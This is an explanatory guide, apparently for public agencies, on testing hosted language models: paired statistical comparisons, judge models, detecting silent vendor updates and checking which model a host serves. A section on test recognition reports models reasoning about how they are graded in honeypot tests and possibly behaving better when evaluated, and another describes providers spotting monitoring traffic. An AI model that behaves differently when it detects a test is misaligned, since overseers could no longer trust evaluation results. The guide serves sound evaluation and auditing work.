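An agency can use far fewer cases if it tests both versions on the same ones. Most cases will have the same result under both versions, so they don't show which is better. *McNemar's test* uses only the cases whose result changes. If the two versions are equally good, a change is as likely to be a gain (wrong to right) as a loss (right to wrong), so the agency checks whether losses outnumber gains by more than chance would explain.

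Suppose an office runs 610 cases on the accepted model and its successor, with these results.

| | Successor acceptable | Successor unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted model acceptable | 530 | 31 |
| Accepted model unacceptable | 12 | 37 |

With b losses and c gains, the test statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c)

The test statistic here is 19² / 43, or 8.4. Any value above 3.84 counts as a change at the 5% significance level. If the two versions were equally good, a result at least this lopsided would occur about four times in a thousand.

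The 610 comes from a similar calculation to the earlier one. If w is the share of cases that get worse and g the share that get better, the agency needs about

n = [1.96√(w + g) + 0.84√(w + g − (w − g)²)]² / (w − g)²

If 5% of cases get worse and 2% get better, the agency needs about 610 cases, each run on both versions. Using the same cases for both versions reduces the number needed most when few results change. If 8% got worse and 5% got better, the fall would still be three points, but the agency would need about 1,130 cases.

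Some cases will switch between right and wrong even if nothing has changed. In the earlier example, where the model gets 8% of cases right half the time, two runs of the same version would disagree on about 4% of cases, half appearing to get worse and half better. An agency should therefore run the accepted version against itself before testing a successor. If many cases switch, it can average several runs per case and compare the averages, though this needs a different paired test.

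A small office with only 200 cases would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of about six points, but would often miss smaller falls. When only a few cases switch between right and wrong, the office should calculate the exact odds, treating each switch as a coin toss. Nine losses and two gains, for example, would not be clear evidence of decline, because a split at least that uneven, in either direction, would happen by luck 6.5% of the time.

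Testing each topic separately also raises the risk of a false alarm. An office that tests ten topics at the 5% level has about a 40% chance of at least one. It can still check individual topics, but it should name the main comparison in advance and retest any topic that seems to have got worse.

The agency doesn't need to run the old version on the day of the comparison if it has stored that version's result for each case. If it kept only the overall 92%, it can't use McNemar's test.

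### People and models as markers

At the $2 per million tokens and 3,000 tokens per request assumed earlier, running 610 cases on two versions would cost about $7. Marking the 1,220 answers at three minutes each would take one person 61 hours, or about eight working days. With five runs per case, marking would take about forty working days.

Software can mark some answers, such as a yes or no on eligibility or an amount of money, without judgement. For the rest, many testers use another language model as a judge and give it the scoring rule. The International Network recommends checking the judge's marks against human marks on a representative sample.

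To check the judge, the agency should count how many of the answers that people rejected the judge also rejected. Overall agreement can mislead because, if 92% of answers are acceptable, a judge that passed everything would agree with people 92% of the time without catching a single bad answer. A sample of 100 may contain only eight rejected answers, so the agency should add more known failures. Human markers need a similar check. Two people who each passed 92% of answers at random would agree about 85% of the time, so 90% agreement between colleagues is only about five percentage points above chance. Markers should not know which version wrote each answer.

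Even an imperfect judge can save work if people correct for its errors using a method called *prediction-powered inference*. Suppose the judge passes 94% of 2,000 answers. People mark a random 200 of them and pass 90%, while the judge passes 93% of the same 200. The judge's pass rate on that sample is three points too high, so the corrected estimate for all 2,000 is 91%. The margin of error has to include the uncertainty from the human sample.

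The judge is usually a hosted model too, so it can also drift. If it becomes stricter between March and September, the service will seem to have got worse. An agency can check for this by keeping a few hundred old answers with their human marks and having the judge mark them again at each test. The answers haven't changed, so if the judge's marks shift by more than they do between two runs on the same day, the judge has changed. When comparing two versions, an agency should have the same judge mark both sets of answers on the same day. It could also run an open-weight model on its own machine as the judge, so that no host can update it without notice.

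### Keeping the cases private

A model that has seen the test questions in training may score higher on them than on new questions of the same kind. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* describes a programme that tests models on unseen data in a closed environment to address this. The programme's first tasks, which began in 2026, involve image analysis for quantum science, genomics and public safety. An agency can't fully copy this approach with a model hosted by the vendor, because it has to send the vendor every question.

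The agency can limit what the vendor learns from the test. The correct answers and the scoring rule should never leave the agency, and nobody should paste them into a prompt for a judge model from the same vendor. The agency could also write twice as many cases as it needs and keep half of them unsent until the next big decision. If the model then does much better on the used cases than on the fresh ones, the vendor may have trained on the used ones. This check reliably detects only large effects. With 300 cases in each group, the gap would need to be about seven points.

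It helps if the contract bars the vendor from training on government data and gives the agency an explicit right to test the model. A vendor's standard terms may well allow it to keep requests for other purposes, so the agency should settle this before sending the first test case.

### What government testing programmes offer

In the United States, GSA runs USAi, a shared platform where federal staff can use models from several developers. GSA presented it as a way to explore models "prior to making procurement decisions". According to FedScoop's *USAi tool lets agencies test for AI biases, GSA official says* (2025), before offering a model, GSA checks it for unsafe output such as hate speech, measures how well it answers questions, and has testers try to break it. Users can then compare models side by side and see which have the highest and lowest bias scores. Each agency gets its own copy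 of the platform, and GSA can't see usage data from other agencies' copies.

The report gives no scores or pass marks. A purchasing officer would learn from it that GSA had tested a model, but not how well the model performed.

GSA's account of the platform's purpose has also shifted. In 2025 its chief AI officer, Zach Whitman, didn't expect agencies to use USAi in the long term, and its chief information officer, David Shive, said users had an obligation to vet models themselves. By October 2026, agencies were paying a platform fee plus usage costs. In FedScoop's *What do agencies get now that USAi isn't free?* (2026), Ryan Palmer, GSA's architecture lead for AI, says GSA handles the "boring work" of acquisition and testing so that agencies "can just rapidly turn the key".

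Shive's advice is the safer of the two. GSA can check once, on everyone's behalf, whether a model produces hate speech, but it can't check whether the model correctly applies one benefits office's rules on bank statements. GSA's results also apply only to the model as USAi serves it, not to the same model inside an integrator's application.

In March 2026, GSA brought in the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that measures what leading AI models can do and how secure they are. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) outlines plans for guidelines on testing before deployment and tools for measuring performance afterwards. GSA says CAISI will also help test models in real federal workflows, and that the two organizations will produce checklists for other agencies. These announcements report no findings.

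CAISI and NIST's Information Technology Laboratory analysed 22 leading models on three public benchmarks. A group of models averaged about 83% on two tasks, one with word problems about a simple table and the other with logical arguments. NIST reports that models were more consistent on the table problems than on the logic task when they saw the same question again, but their scores varied more from one question to another. If a benefits office's model consistently gets the same questions wrong, the office could warn its staff about them. It couldn't list those questions if the model's answers to the same question varied, and would have to tell staff to check every answer.

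NIST has also drafted two general guides. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces a guide for technical staff, on which NIST also invited comments from procurement specialists until the end of March 2026. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) describes a four-stage method for building an assessment around an organisation's own goals. The second guide is probably closer to what an agency needs, though it was still a draft when comments closed in October.

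Outside the United States, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority publishes a starter kit for testing applications built on language models. The International Network refers testers to the kit for advice on small trial runs and human spot checks. Moonshot, from Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, and Inspect, from the UK's AI Security Institute, are software tools that send questions to a model, handle errors and log the results. Both include many public benchmarks, which are convenient for a first comparison. Neither provides a ready-made assessment of any particular service, and an agency still has to supply its own test cases.

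### When a model recognises a test

A model may behave differently when a question suggests that it is being tested. OpenAI uses *metagaming* to mean reasoning about feedback or oversight that goes outside the task's scenario. It reports an increase in such reasoning across alignment tests, capability tests and games. Metagaming is not harmful in itself, but a model that infers how it will be graded could behave as the grader wants during the test without behaving that way in ordinary use.

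OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) tracks metagaming that appears in a model's written reasoning. OpenAI tested the model with a honeypot, a trap that offers a forbidden shortcut. GPT-6 Astra never tried to take the shortcut, but in about half of the runs it reasoned about how it would be graded, so this result is weak evidence of how it behaves when it detects no sign of a test. In September 2026, OpenAI added to the card that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". Its November system card for a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, reports more signs that the model detected when it was being evaluated.

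An agency can't easily look for these signs itself, because many hosted services return only a summary of a model's reasoning, or none of it. Even a full record wouldn't rule out that the model recognised the test, since, as the International Network points out, a model may do so without writing it down.

The danger is also probably smaller for a benefits office than for a laboratory testing whether a model will break rules. A question about bank statements gives a model little reason to misbehave in either setting. It might still answer exam-like questions more carefully, which would make the office's score too high. The best defence is to test with real questions, including their original typing errors. The office can also measure the effect by writing 200 cases in two forms, one as a caseworker typed it and one as a tidy exam question, and comparing the results with McNemar's test. If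 the tidy versions score ten points higher, either the model is treating them as a test or it struggles with untidy questions. Both are reasons to trust the score on the caseworkers' versions.

### When a provider recognises the traffic

A provider could detect a test even if the model doesn't. Ristea and Mavroudis describe a hypothetical hostile provider that could infer a checker's methods from public benchmarks, standard auditing practice or its own request logs. An acceptance test can be easy to spot if, for example, a new account sends 500 questions at two in the morning and repeats each one exactly five times.

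Test traffic can be treated differently from everyday traffic even when no one is acting in bad faith. An application may store its answer to a question and return the same text when the question is repeated, so five runs would show no variation. A test at night may reach lightly loaded machines, while caseworkers at ten in the morning get slower service or, with some hosts, perhaps a lighter model. The agency should ask the integrator whether the application stores answers and, if so, turn that feature off for the repeated runs.

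The agency can also make the test look like ordinary work. During a pilot, 20 caseworkers could each send about 30 of the 610 cases from their own accounts over two weeks. After launch, an office that sends 40,000 requests a day could send 61 cases a day for ten working days, which would be about 0.15% of its traffic. Exact repeats would still stand out in the provider's logs. Rewording the cases would hide them better, but new wording can change the answer, so the agency should first run both wordings on the accepted version and count how many scores change.

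## Detecting unannounced changes

A vendor can change a model after the agency has accepted it and keep the same name. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) had language models decide whether to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in name and university, and ran the test three times over 13 months. Of the four models in the September 2025 round, only one was still available a year later under the same name and through the same access route. It still preferred founders from elite universities, but the preference had shrunk to about four-fifths of its earlier size, and the overall pattern of bias had changed by more than chance would explain. An agency still quoting the 2025 figures for that model would have been wrong.

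Repeating the acceptance test would reveal many such changes, but marking 610 answers takes one person about 30 hours. Cheaper tests skip the marking. They check whether today's answers come from the same distribution as the answers the agency stored at acceptance, and a computer can do that without knowing which answers are right. The agency compares the service with its own past, so it doesn't need a copy of the model. (A comparison with a trusted copy can show which model a host is running, which is a separate question.)

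The prompts have to stay fixed. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that users, their questions and the documents a system retrieves all change over time. A benefits office that monitored its caseworkers' live questions would probably get an alarm at the start of every tax season, even if the model had not changed.

### Comparing samples of text

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test that needs nothing except the model's text. An agency could run it as follows. At acceptance in March, it sends each of 25 prompts ten times and stores the 250 answers. In September it does the same again. For each prompt, a program then compares the answers in pairs and counts the positions at which both have the same character. This gives three averages, which the program combines:

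difference = (average match within March) + (average match within September) − 2 × (average match between March and September)

If the model hasn't changed, a March answer resembles a September answer as closely as it resembles another March answer, so the three averages are about equal and the difference is close to zero. If March answers match each other in 24 positions on average, September answers in 25, and mixed pairs in only 19, the difference is 24 + 25 − (2 × 19), or 11.

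The program uses a *permutation test* to check whether a difference of 11 is unusual. It repeatedly shuffles the answers between the two dates and recalculates the difference. If almost no shuffle produces a difference as large as 11, chance is a poor explanation.

Gao and colleagues tried the method on five open-weight models, comparing each with compressed copies and with copies that added a hidden watermark to their text. With ten answers per prompt and a 5% false-alarm rate, the median power was 77.4%, though the test was much weaker against the mildest compression. It could also detect additional training, with power above 50% after only 42 steps. This held even when the training data was computer code and the test prompts asked the model to continue Wikipedia articles, so an agency's test questions don't have to match the subject of an update to detect it.

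Those results come from comparing tokens, but most services return only text, so the test has to compare characters, which is harder. It still detected every swap between models from different families this way, but its power fell to about 75% for some pairs of closely related Llama models, and it detected compression and watermarks less often.

The agency can choose what counts as a match. If it treats any two acceptable answers as matching, the test will detect only changes in how often the model's answers are acceptable. That would prevent alarms over harmless rewording, but someone would have to grade the answers, and the test would miss more changes.

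### Comparing log probabilities

Where a service returns log probabilities, an agency can detect much smaller changes with much shorter answers. Chauvin and colleagues send a one-letter prompt, "x", ask for a single token in reply, and record the log probabilities of the most likely candidates. They repeat the request, average the values for each token, and compare the averages from two periods. The statistic is the mean absolute difference:

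S = (1/m) × Σ_i |a_i − b_i|

where m is the number of different tokens seen, and a_i and b_i are the average log probabilities of token i in the first and second periods. If a token drops out of the top few in one reply, the method fills the gap with the lowest value in that reply, since the missing value can't be higher.

Suppose an agency takes ten readings in March and ten in September, and three tokens appear.

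| Token | March average | September average | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | −0.20 | −0.26 | 0.06 |
| Second | −1.80 | −1.62 | 0.18 |
| Third | −4.10 | −4.22 | 0.12 |

The differences add up to 0.36, so S is 0.12. To judge that figure, the agency pools all 20 readings, splits them at random into two groups of ten, and recalculates S. It does this 10,000 times. If 40 of the shuffles give an S of 0.12 or more, the p-value is 0.004, and the agency can conclude at the 1% level that the distribution has changed. If the readings fluctuate so widely that 2,300 shuffles reach 0.12, the p-value is 0.23, and the agency has no reason for alarm.

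In this example, the probability of the first token fell from about 82% to 77%. An agency that saw only the chosen words would need about 1,000 replies from each month to have an 80% chance of detecting that fall.

The shuffling assumes that readings from an unchanged service are interchangeable. Ten requests sent in the same minute may all reach one machine, while ten sent in September reach another. The test could then report a difference between machines as a change in the model. Spreading the readings over a day or more makes this error less likely.

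Chauvin and colleagues compared the sensitivity of three methods on 290 altered copies of five open-weight models. They counted how often a changed copy gave a larger statistic than an unchanged one, where guessing would score 50%. Log-probability tracking scored 91.5%, repeating 100 multiple-choice algebra questions scored 87.8%, and model equality testing scored 67.0%. When weights were deleted, log-probability tracking was reliable even if only one in 1,024 was missing. The algebra questions were reliable only when at least one in 16 was missing, and model equality testing only when at least half were. All three methods had trouble detecting LoRA, a form of light retraining that changes the weights very little.

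At GPT-4.1's prices, a year of hourly checks would cost $0.14 with log probabilities, $146 with model equality testing and $332 with the algebra questions. These figures assume one reply per prompt each hour, so a sample of ten takes ten hours to collect. The difference in cost matters most to researchers who monitor hundreds of services. An agency with one model could run a full text comparison with 250 new answers every day for about $60 a year.

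### A field study of 189 endpoints

The low price let Chauvin and colleagues check 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, a rate of 0.86 changes per endpoint per year.

Each hour, the researchers compared the latest 24 readings with the previous 24. Instead of using the 1% test, they flagged a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. That rule would not have flagged the 0.12 in the worked example, so the study probably missed many small changes. It would also tend to miss gradual ones, because a model may change very little from one day to the next but a lot over three months. An agency should therefore compare new readings with those taken at acceptance as well as with last week's.

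Open-weight models accounted for 34 of the 37 suspected changes. They made up most of the endpoints, but they also had more changes per year of tracking. OpenAI, xAI and Azure had three suspected changes in a combined 11.3 years of tracking, or about one every four years. The other seven providers had 34 in 31.5 years, slightly more than one a year. An agency that chooses an open-weight model for its stability and then rents it from a host may therefore find it less stable than expected.

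The study found no change on any of OpenAI's 19 endpoints. One of them was the dated model name gpt-4o-2024-08-06, for which Ristea and Mavroudis later counted 129 configuration labels in two months. The two studies covered different periods, and the first study's rule for flagging changes was strict. Still, the contrast suggests that most new labels did not mean a large change in the model's answers.

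Nobody knows how many of the 37 flagged changes were real. The providers that replied would not give details. Two of the changes appeared on both the free and the paid version of the same endpoint, so the number of separate events is slightly below 37.

### Prompts with two nearly tied answers

Many services return no log probabilities. For these services, Chauvin and colleagues developed a method that looks for *border inputs*, which are prompts where the model's two most likely next tokens have almost the same score.

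The temperature formula explains why such prompts are so sensitive. With two tokens whose scores differ by d, the probability of the leading one is 1 / (1 + exp(−d/T)). If the scores are tied, each token appears half the time at any temperature. If an update then raises one score by 0.05, that token's probability rises from 50% to 51% at temperature 1, which is hard to notice. At temperature 0.01, it rises to 99%. Chauvin and colleagues proved that, as the temperature approaches zero, the signal-to-noise ratio of a tied prompt grows without limit, while the signal from an ordinary prompt disappears.

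An agency would first send many very short prompts at the lowest temperature, three times each, and keep those that produce more than one answer. It would send each of these another 50 times to record a baseline. At each later check, it would send the same prompts a few times and see whether both answers expected from the baseline still appear.

With one prompt and three replies, that simple rule would give far too many false alarms. If two answers are equally likely, three replies will all match 25% of the time, and ten replies will all match 0.2% of the time. Chauvin and colleagues instead use five prompts with three replies each and average the change in the share of each answer, which gives a better result for the same number of requests.

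In laboratory tests, this version scored about 90%, compared with 91.5% for log-probability tracking on the same measure, and hourly checks cost $2.20 a year. The closest text-only alternative, model equality testing at temperature zero, scored 88% and cost $67, about thirty times as much.

The team then looked for border inputs on 131 commercial endpoints. They found at least one on 73% of the endpoints with 1,000 candidate prompts, and on 76% with 2,000. They also monitored 53 endpoints from an earlier list daily for 23 days and detected eight lasting changes. One of these has independent support in the change log of the host Together AI, which shows that the company began sending requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a larger model, Ministral-3-14B, on 29 January 2026.

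The team limited the 131 endpoints to those with an average price of at most $0.50 per million tokens, which excludes the leading commercial models. A prompt that is finely balanced on one model is no more likely than any other prompt to be balanced on a different model, so an agency would have to find a new set of prompts after every approved upgrade.

| Method | What it compares | What the interface must allow | Hourly checks for a year |
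|---|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing | Whole answers | Text only | $146 |
| Log-probability tracking | Probabilities of the first token | Log probabilities | $0.14 |
| Border-input tracking | First word of the answer | A temperature at or near zero | $2.20 |

### What current models allow

The two cheap methods depend on settings that many newer models do not offer. Only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues reached through OpenRouter returned log probabilities, and access can change without notice. Between 16:00 and 17:00 UTC on 24 September 2025, GPT-4.1 requests for fewer than 16 tokens began to fail through OpenRouter, although OpenAI's own API still accepted them.

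The main obstacle now is reasoning, the text that many models generate for themselves before they answer. Reasoning varies from run to run, so the first visible word does too, which makes a near-tie hard to isolate. AWS's *Claude Fable 5* states that customers can't turn the model's reasoning off and that the temperature must be 1.0 or unset. Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* keeps both restrictions for the successor. Border-input tracking, as published, therefore doesn't work on these models.

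The available settings differ between OpenAI's models, particularly newer reasoning models, according to *Create chat completion*, the company's reference page for developers. Customers can switch reasoning off in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reports that gpt-5.4 returned log probabilities with reasoning off, while gpt-5.4-mini rejected the same request. A user in another thread, *New Responses reasoning.content, reasoning.mode, prompt_cache_options not documented by rejecting models*, writes that more of the reasoning models now accept a temperature setting when reasoning is off. An agency can find out which settings its own model accepts by sending two or three trial requests during the pilot.

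An agency's monitoring program should check that the service applies the temperature it requests, because a service can accept the setting and ignore it. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, OpenRouter ignores any temperature a customer sends for Claude 5 Sonnet. A program that requested zero would receive answers with the usual randomness and no error message. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) reports a similar problem. The study requested a temperature of 0.5 from every model, but two OpenAI models accepted only 1.0, and the gateway didn't report which value it had applied for kimi-k2.5.

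Model equality testing avoids most of these difficulties because Gao and colleagues designed it for temperature 1 and it needs only the final text. An agency can also run it through the caseworkers' own application, so it can detect changes to the system prompt or retrieval that a bare "x" sent to the API would miss. However, its published power figures come from 2024 models that did not reason before answering, so an agency would have to measure the false-alarm rate on its own service.

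Reasoning also makes the test more expensive. Claude Fable 5.1 costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. If each of the 250 answers uses 500 output tokens, including the reasoning, one test costs about $6.40. Daily tests would cost around $2,300 a year and weekly tests about $330.

Two methods from the second half of 2026 need neither log probabilities nor a low temperature. One of them, described in *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026), asks a model trivial questions, such as naming a random number between 1 and 100, and records how often it gives each answer. Models strongly favor certain answers, and these differ from model to model. Testing 165 models in four languages cost about $0.21 per model. An agency could record the answer frequencies at acceptance and compare them later, but Bruckner designed the method to tell different models apart and did not measure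 how well it detects a small update. The study also left out models whose reasoning cannot be turned off.

*Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (Zhang, Zhang and Liu, 2026) tests whether a service has cut the amount of reasoning its model does. A vendor could lower this setting to save money, and Anthropic openly lowered Claude Code's default in March 2026. The tester sends the same puzzle twice in random order, once at the level the customer pays for and once at a lower level. If the service has quietly reduced the paid level to the lower one, each answer is equally likely to be the better one. If the answers at the paid level are consistently better, the customer is getting more than the lower level provides. In a controlled trial, the test wrongly cleared 3.7% of the services that had cut the reasoning.

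Zhang and colleagues compare the service with itself on the same day because stored results proved unreliable. For one model and one set of puzzles, the gap in accuracy between the two reasoning levels ranged from 7 to 26 percentage points across four dates. An agency that keeps a baseline for reasoning should therefore record it on several days before treating any single result as normal. The method could certify only 20 of the 27 models the team tried, and it requires access to the reasoning setting, which an integrator's application may not provide.

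### False alarms in repeated tests

An agency that runs a test with a 1% false-alarm rate every hour carries out 720 tests in 30 days. If the model does not change, the agency should expect about seven false alarms in that time. Staff who investigate seven false alarms a month will soon stop taking alarms seriously.

An agency can reduce false alarms by acting only on two alarms in a row. If the tests are independent and each has a 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance that two particular tests both give one is one in 10,000. At 720 tests a month, that comes to about 0.07 false alarms a month, or less than one a year. However, detection takes longer. If each test has an 80% chance of detecting a real change, a single alarm takes 1.25 tests on average, and two in a row take about 2.8. For a small change that each test has only a 30% chance of detecting, the average wait grows from about three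 tests to 14.

The calculation fails if the tests share data. In the 189-endpoint study, each hourly comparison used 48 readings, 47 of them also used in the previous hour's comparison. A false alarm in one would very probably recur in the next, so two in a row would be weak evidence of a change, and each test needs fresh readings. Tests that use the same stored baseline also share anything unusual about the day the agency recorded it, which is a reason to make the baseline several times larger than the later samples.

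Many teams have a language model score their product's answers and rerun a standard test at the 5% level whenever a new score arrives. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) found that this practice gave a false alarm on 75% of score streams in which nothing had changed. When Li did introduce a change, 16 of the test's 60 detections came before the change.

Some newer tests allow a team to look at the results as often as it likes. They treat the evidence as winnings in a fair game. A player starts with $1 and before each round stakes a fixed share f of the money on a particular outcome. After n rounds the player has

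W = (1 + f·X_1) × (1 + f·X_2) × … × (1 + f·X_n)

where X is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie. If wins and losses are equally likely, the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most one in 20, however long the game continues. A tester who raises an alarm at $20 therefore has a false-alarm rate of at most 5% over the whole period, not 5% per look.

An agency could use this method to check whether answers are getting worse. Each day, a staff member compares a stored answer from March with a new answer to the same question, without knowing which is which, and picks the better one. The agency bets on the March answer each time and uses each stored answer only once. If it stakes half its money on each bet, eight straight wins for March turn $1 into $25.63 and trigger the alarm. A milder decline takes longer to detect. If the March answer wins 65% of the time and the agency stakes 30%, it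 takes roughly 65 pairs to trigger the alarm.

Hourly tests may be unnecessary. One test a day at the 1% significance level gives about four false alarms a year, and most agencies could not respond to a real change within an hour. The agency should choose an interval short enough that it could correct the wrong letters sent between tests.

### What an alarm leaves open

When a test on fixed prompts detects a change, the agency knows that the service is answering those prompts differently, but not why. *Silent Updates* (2026) points out that, for a closed model, outsiders cannot directly tell whether the provider changed the model or the way it runs. In one of the 37 changes that Chauvin and colleagues detected, the tokens were different but their probabilities were the same, probably because of a superficial change in how the service turned tokens into text.

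A large statistical difference may also be harmless. Gao and colleagues compared hosts of the same model and found that differences in their text accounted for only about 39% of the variation in their accuracy on programming tasks. An alarm is therefore a reason to rerun the acceptance cases, which can show whether the answers have got worse.

*Pay Only for Disagreement* (September 2026) describes a method that should reduce the amount of marking people do in that second step. As in McNemar's test, only cases where the two versions' verdicts differ affect the comparison, so people need to mark only those. In the main simulations, the method detected 651 of 660 declines of two percentage points or more within 5,000 cases. It gave no false alarms in 2,406 trials where the update had done no harm. The method suits questions with a yes or no answer, such as eligibility. It would save little work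 on letters to claimants, because the two versions' letters will almost always differ in wording and someone would have to read both.

The opposite error, missing a change, is more worrying because a harmful change can leave the answers to the test prompts unaffected. If the vendor added a filter that blocks questions about domestic violence, the log probabilities after "x" would stay the same. A new line in the system prompt about one kind of benefit might have no visible effect on the answers to 25 general questions. Chauvin and colleagues acknowledge that a provider could also make answers shorter at busy times without altering the first token, which is all their methods examine.

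A single overall score can also hide changes. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that one of its measures halved under a pinned model name while a closely related one did not change. Li simulated a drop in quality confined to one topic. A monitor that pooled all the topics missed the drop at every level of sampling tried, while one that tracked each topic separately could find it. A benefits office should therefore use separate prompts and keep separate results for its most sensitive subjects, with a stricter threshold for each to limit the total number of false alarms.

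According to *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026), a measure chosen in advance may have little or no power to detect a change if the model changes in some other respect. The paper proposes a method that aims to learn from past data which kinds of difference to look for, while still limiting false alarms. Adaptive methods like this could help an agency that doesn't know what changes to expect, but they can learn only from the prompts the agency sends.

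Faults that affect a small share of requests are hard to catch too. If 16% of readings shift by 1.0, the average log probability moves by 0.16, which a good test may detect. If only 1% shift, the average moves by 0.01, which is too small to distinguish from ordinary fluctuation. Complaints from caseworkers may reveal such a fault sooner than any of these tests.

A provider could also recognise the monitoring, since an account that sends the letter "x" every hour is easy to identify. It could then send that account stored replies while changing the model for everyone else. Chauvin and colleagues think the risk to the provider's reputation would discourage this. Agencies can also make the monitoring harder to recognise with the precautions that disguise an acceptance test, such as spreading private, ordinary-looking prompts across staff accounts.

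## Checking which model is being served

A service can match its acceptance-test baseline in every later test and still be running the wrong model. If the host was already serving a compressed copy on the day of the acceptance test, the baseline was recorded from that copy, and later tests will correctly show no change.

Checking which model is being served matters even when acceptance results are good, because the agency is paying for the named model and the developer's system card applies only to that model. Acceptance tests are also poor at catching a host that substitutes a cheaper model for only some requests. Suppose the named model answers 92% of cases acceptably and the cheaper one 80%. A host that sends one request in ten to the cheaper model would score 90.8% on average, which a test of 500 cases can't reliably distinguish from 92%.

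### Comparing the service with a copy of the weights

When a model's weights are public, an agency can run its own copy as a reference. It could reuse Gao and colleagues' text comparison, using answers from the local copy instead of those stored in March, but the repeated prompts could let the provider detect the test.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye et al., 2025) describes a test that sends each question to the host only once. The tester collects one answer from the host and 100 from the local copy. A program scores each answer by how far down its words fall in the local model's list of likely next tokens, then ranks the host's answer against the other 100. If the host runs the same model, its answer is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking. Over 100 questions the ranks should spread evenly, so a cluster at one end suggests that the host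 is running something else.

The researchers averaged the test's power over every share of substituted requests, from none to all. The average was 0.86 to 0.90 when a host had secretly added instructions meant to override the model's safety training, and 0.39 to 0.64 when the host served copies compressed to 4 bits per weight. For 8-bit copies of two of the three models, it was 0.05, about what a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would average if there were nothing to detect.

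An alarm doesn't prove that a host is dishonest. When Zhu and colleagues compared a small Llama model on two commercial hosts, Nebius and Novita, with their own copy, the test raised an alarm in at least 96% of trials. Moving their copy to another type of processor raised one in only 9%. The hosts may have served a compressed model, or just used different software or settings. A character-by-character comparison also flagged Hugging Face's Mistral service every time, because the service left out the space at the start of each answer. With the space restored, the comparison flagged it in 21% of trials.

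Honest hosts choose their own temperature, exclude unlikely tokens, penalise repetition and add default system prompts, usually without documenting any of it. Each choice makes the answers differ from those of the agency's copy of the model. An agency that treats every difference as evidence of substitution will wrongly accuse honest hosts, but if it loosens the test enough to clear them all, it may not detect any substitution.

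### API-TAIL

*API-TAIL*, published in October 2026 by Haocheng Mei and colleagues at the company TokenRhythm Technologies, presents a test for this problem. The test is based on the observation that changing a host's settings makes all of its answers a little more or less surprising, while a substitute model produces a few answers that stay very surprising whatever the settings.

The tester first sends about 200 different questions to the host and feeds each answer through a local copy of the claimed model. The copy gives the probability of every token in the answer. The *surprisal* of a token is minus its log probability, so an unlikely token has a high surprisal. The score of an answer is

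z = Σ_t (s_t − H_t) / √(Σ_t σ_t²)

where s_t is the surprisal of the token at position t, H_t is the average surprisal of the tokens the model itself would choose there, and σ_t² is the variance. Suppose an answer has a total surprisal of 33, and the model's own choices would average 25 with a standard deviation of 4. Its z is 2, which is unremarkable. An answer with a total of 41 has a z of 4.

The tester then looks for a single temperature that fits the whole batch. The program recalculates the scores at every temperature from 0.30 to 1.80, in steps of 0.01, and keeps the temperature at which the scores add up to nearly zero. If the host runs the model at a higher temperature than the tester assumed, this step removes the effect of that difference on the scores.

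Finally, the program counts the answers that still score above 3. In an ideal case, only about one honest answer in 740 would. Real settings produce more, so the tester generates answers locally under 16 to 19 plausible configurations, including various penalties and a default system prompt. For each configuration, the tester finds the count that honest batches exceed only 5% of the time, then uses the largest of these counts as the limit. In the published trials, the limit was between 5 and 8 answers out of 200.

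Mei and colleagues tried this on 26 endpoints that, according to documentation and a short check, served Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B-it without unusual settings. The false-alarm rate was at most 0.069 on every endpoint and well below 0.01 on most. To measure power, the team mixed real answers from substitute models into answers from the claimed model. With 200 requests and one answer in ten substituted, power was at least 0.69 in 13 of 16 cases. The three cases with lower power were all for Qwen3.8-27B.

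| Model answering one request in ten | Short answers, tester's settings | Longer answers, host's default settings |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from an outside host | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-27B from the developer's platform | 42% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a related model | 73% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative | 83% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another developer | 100% | 100% |

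The 0% result is a serious gap. Power in that setting never rose above 7%, even with 400 requests and a quarter of the answers substituted. A previous release is a very plausible substitute, since a host may still have it running and its answers resemble the ordered model's. The same release from an outside host was much easier to detect, so the way a host serves the substitute probably matters. The trials stopped at 25% substitution, so they don't show whether the test would catch a host that never moved to the new release.

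Older tests did worse under these conditions. Mei and colleagues set the rank-based test and Gao and colleagues' comparison to tolerate the same list of honest configurations, and neither had any power against 10% substitution with 200 requests. Both tests were designed for a tester who knows the host's settings, so this doesn't contradict the earlier results. The list has to be broad. When Mei and colleagues removed the penalties from it, API-TAIL raised an alarm on the model developer's own service in 27% of short-answer audits.

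The list also determines what counts as substitution. It includes some copies with compressed weights, so the test is designed to allow some compression. An agency whose contract specifies full precision would have to remove those copies and measure the false-alarm rate again.

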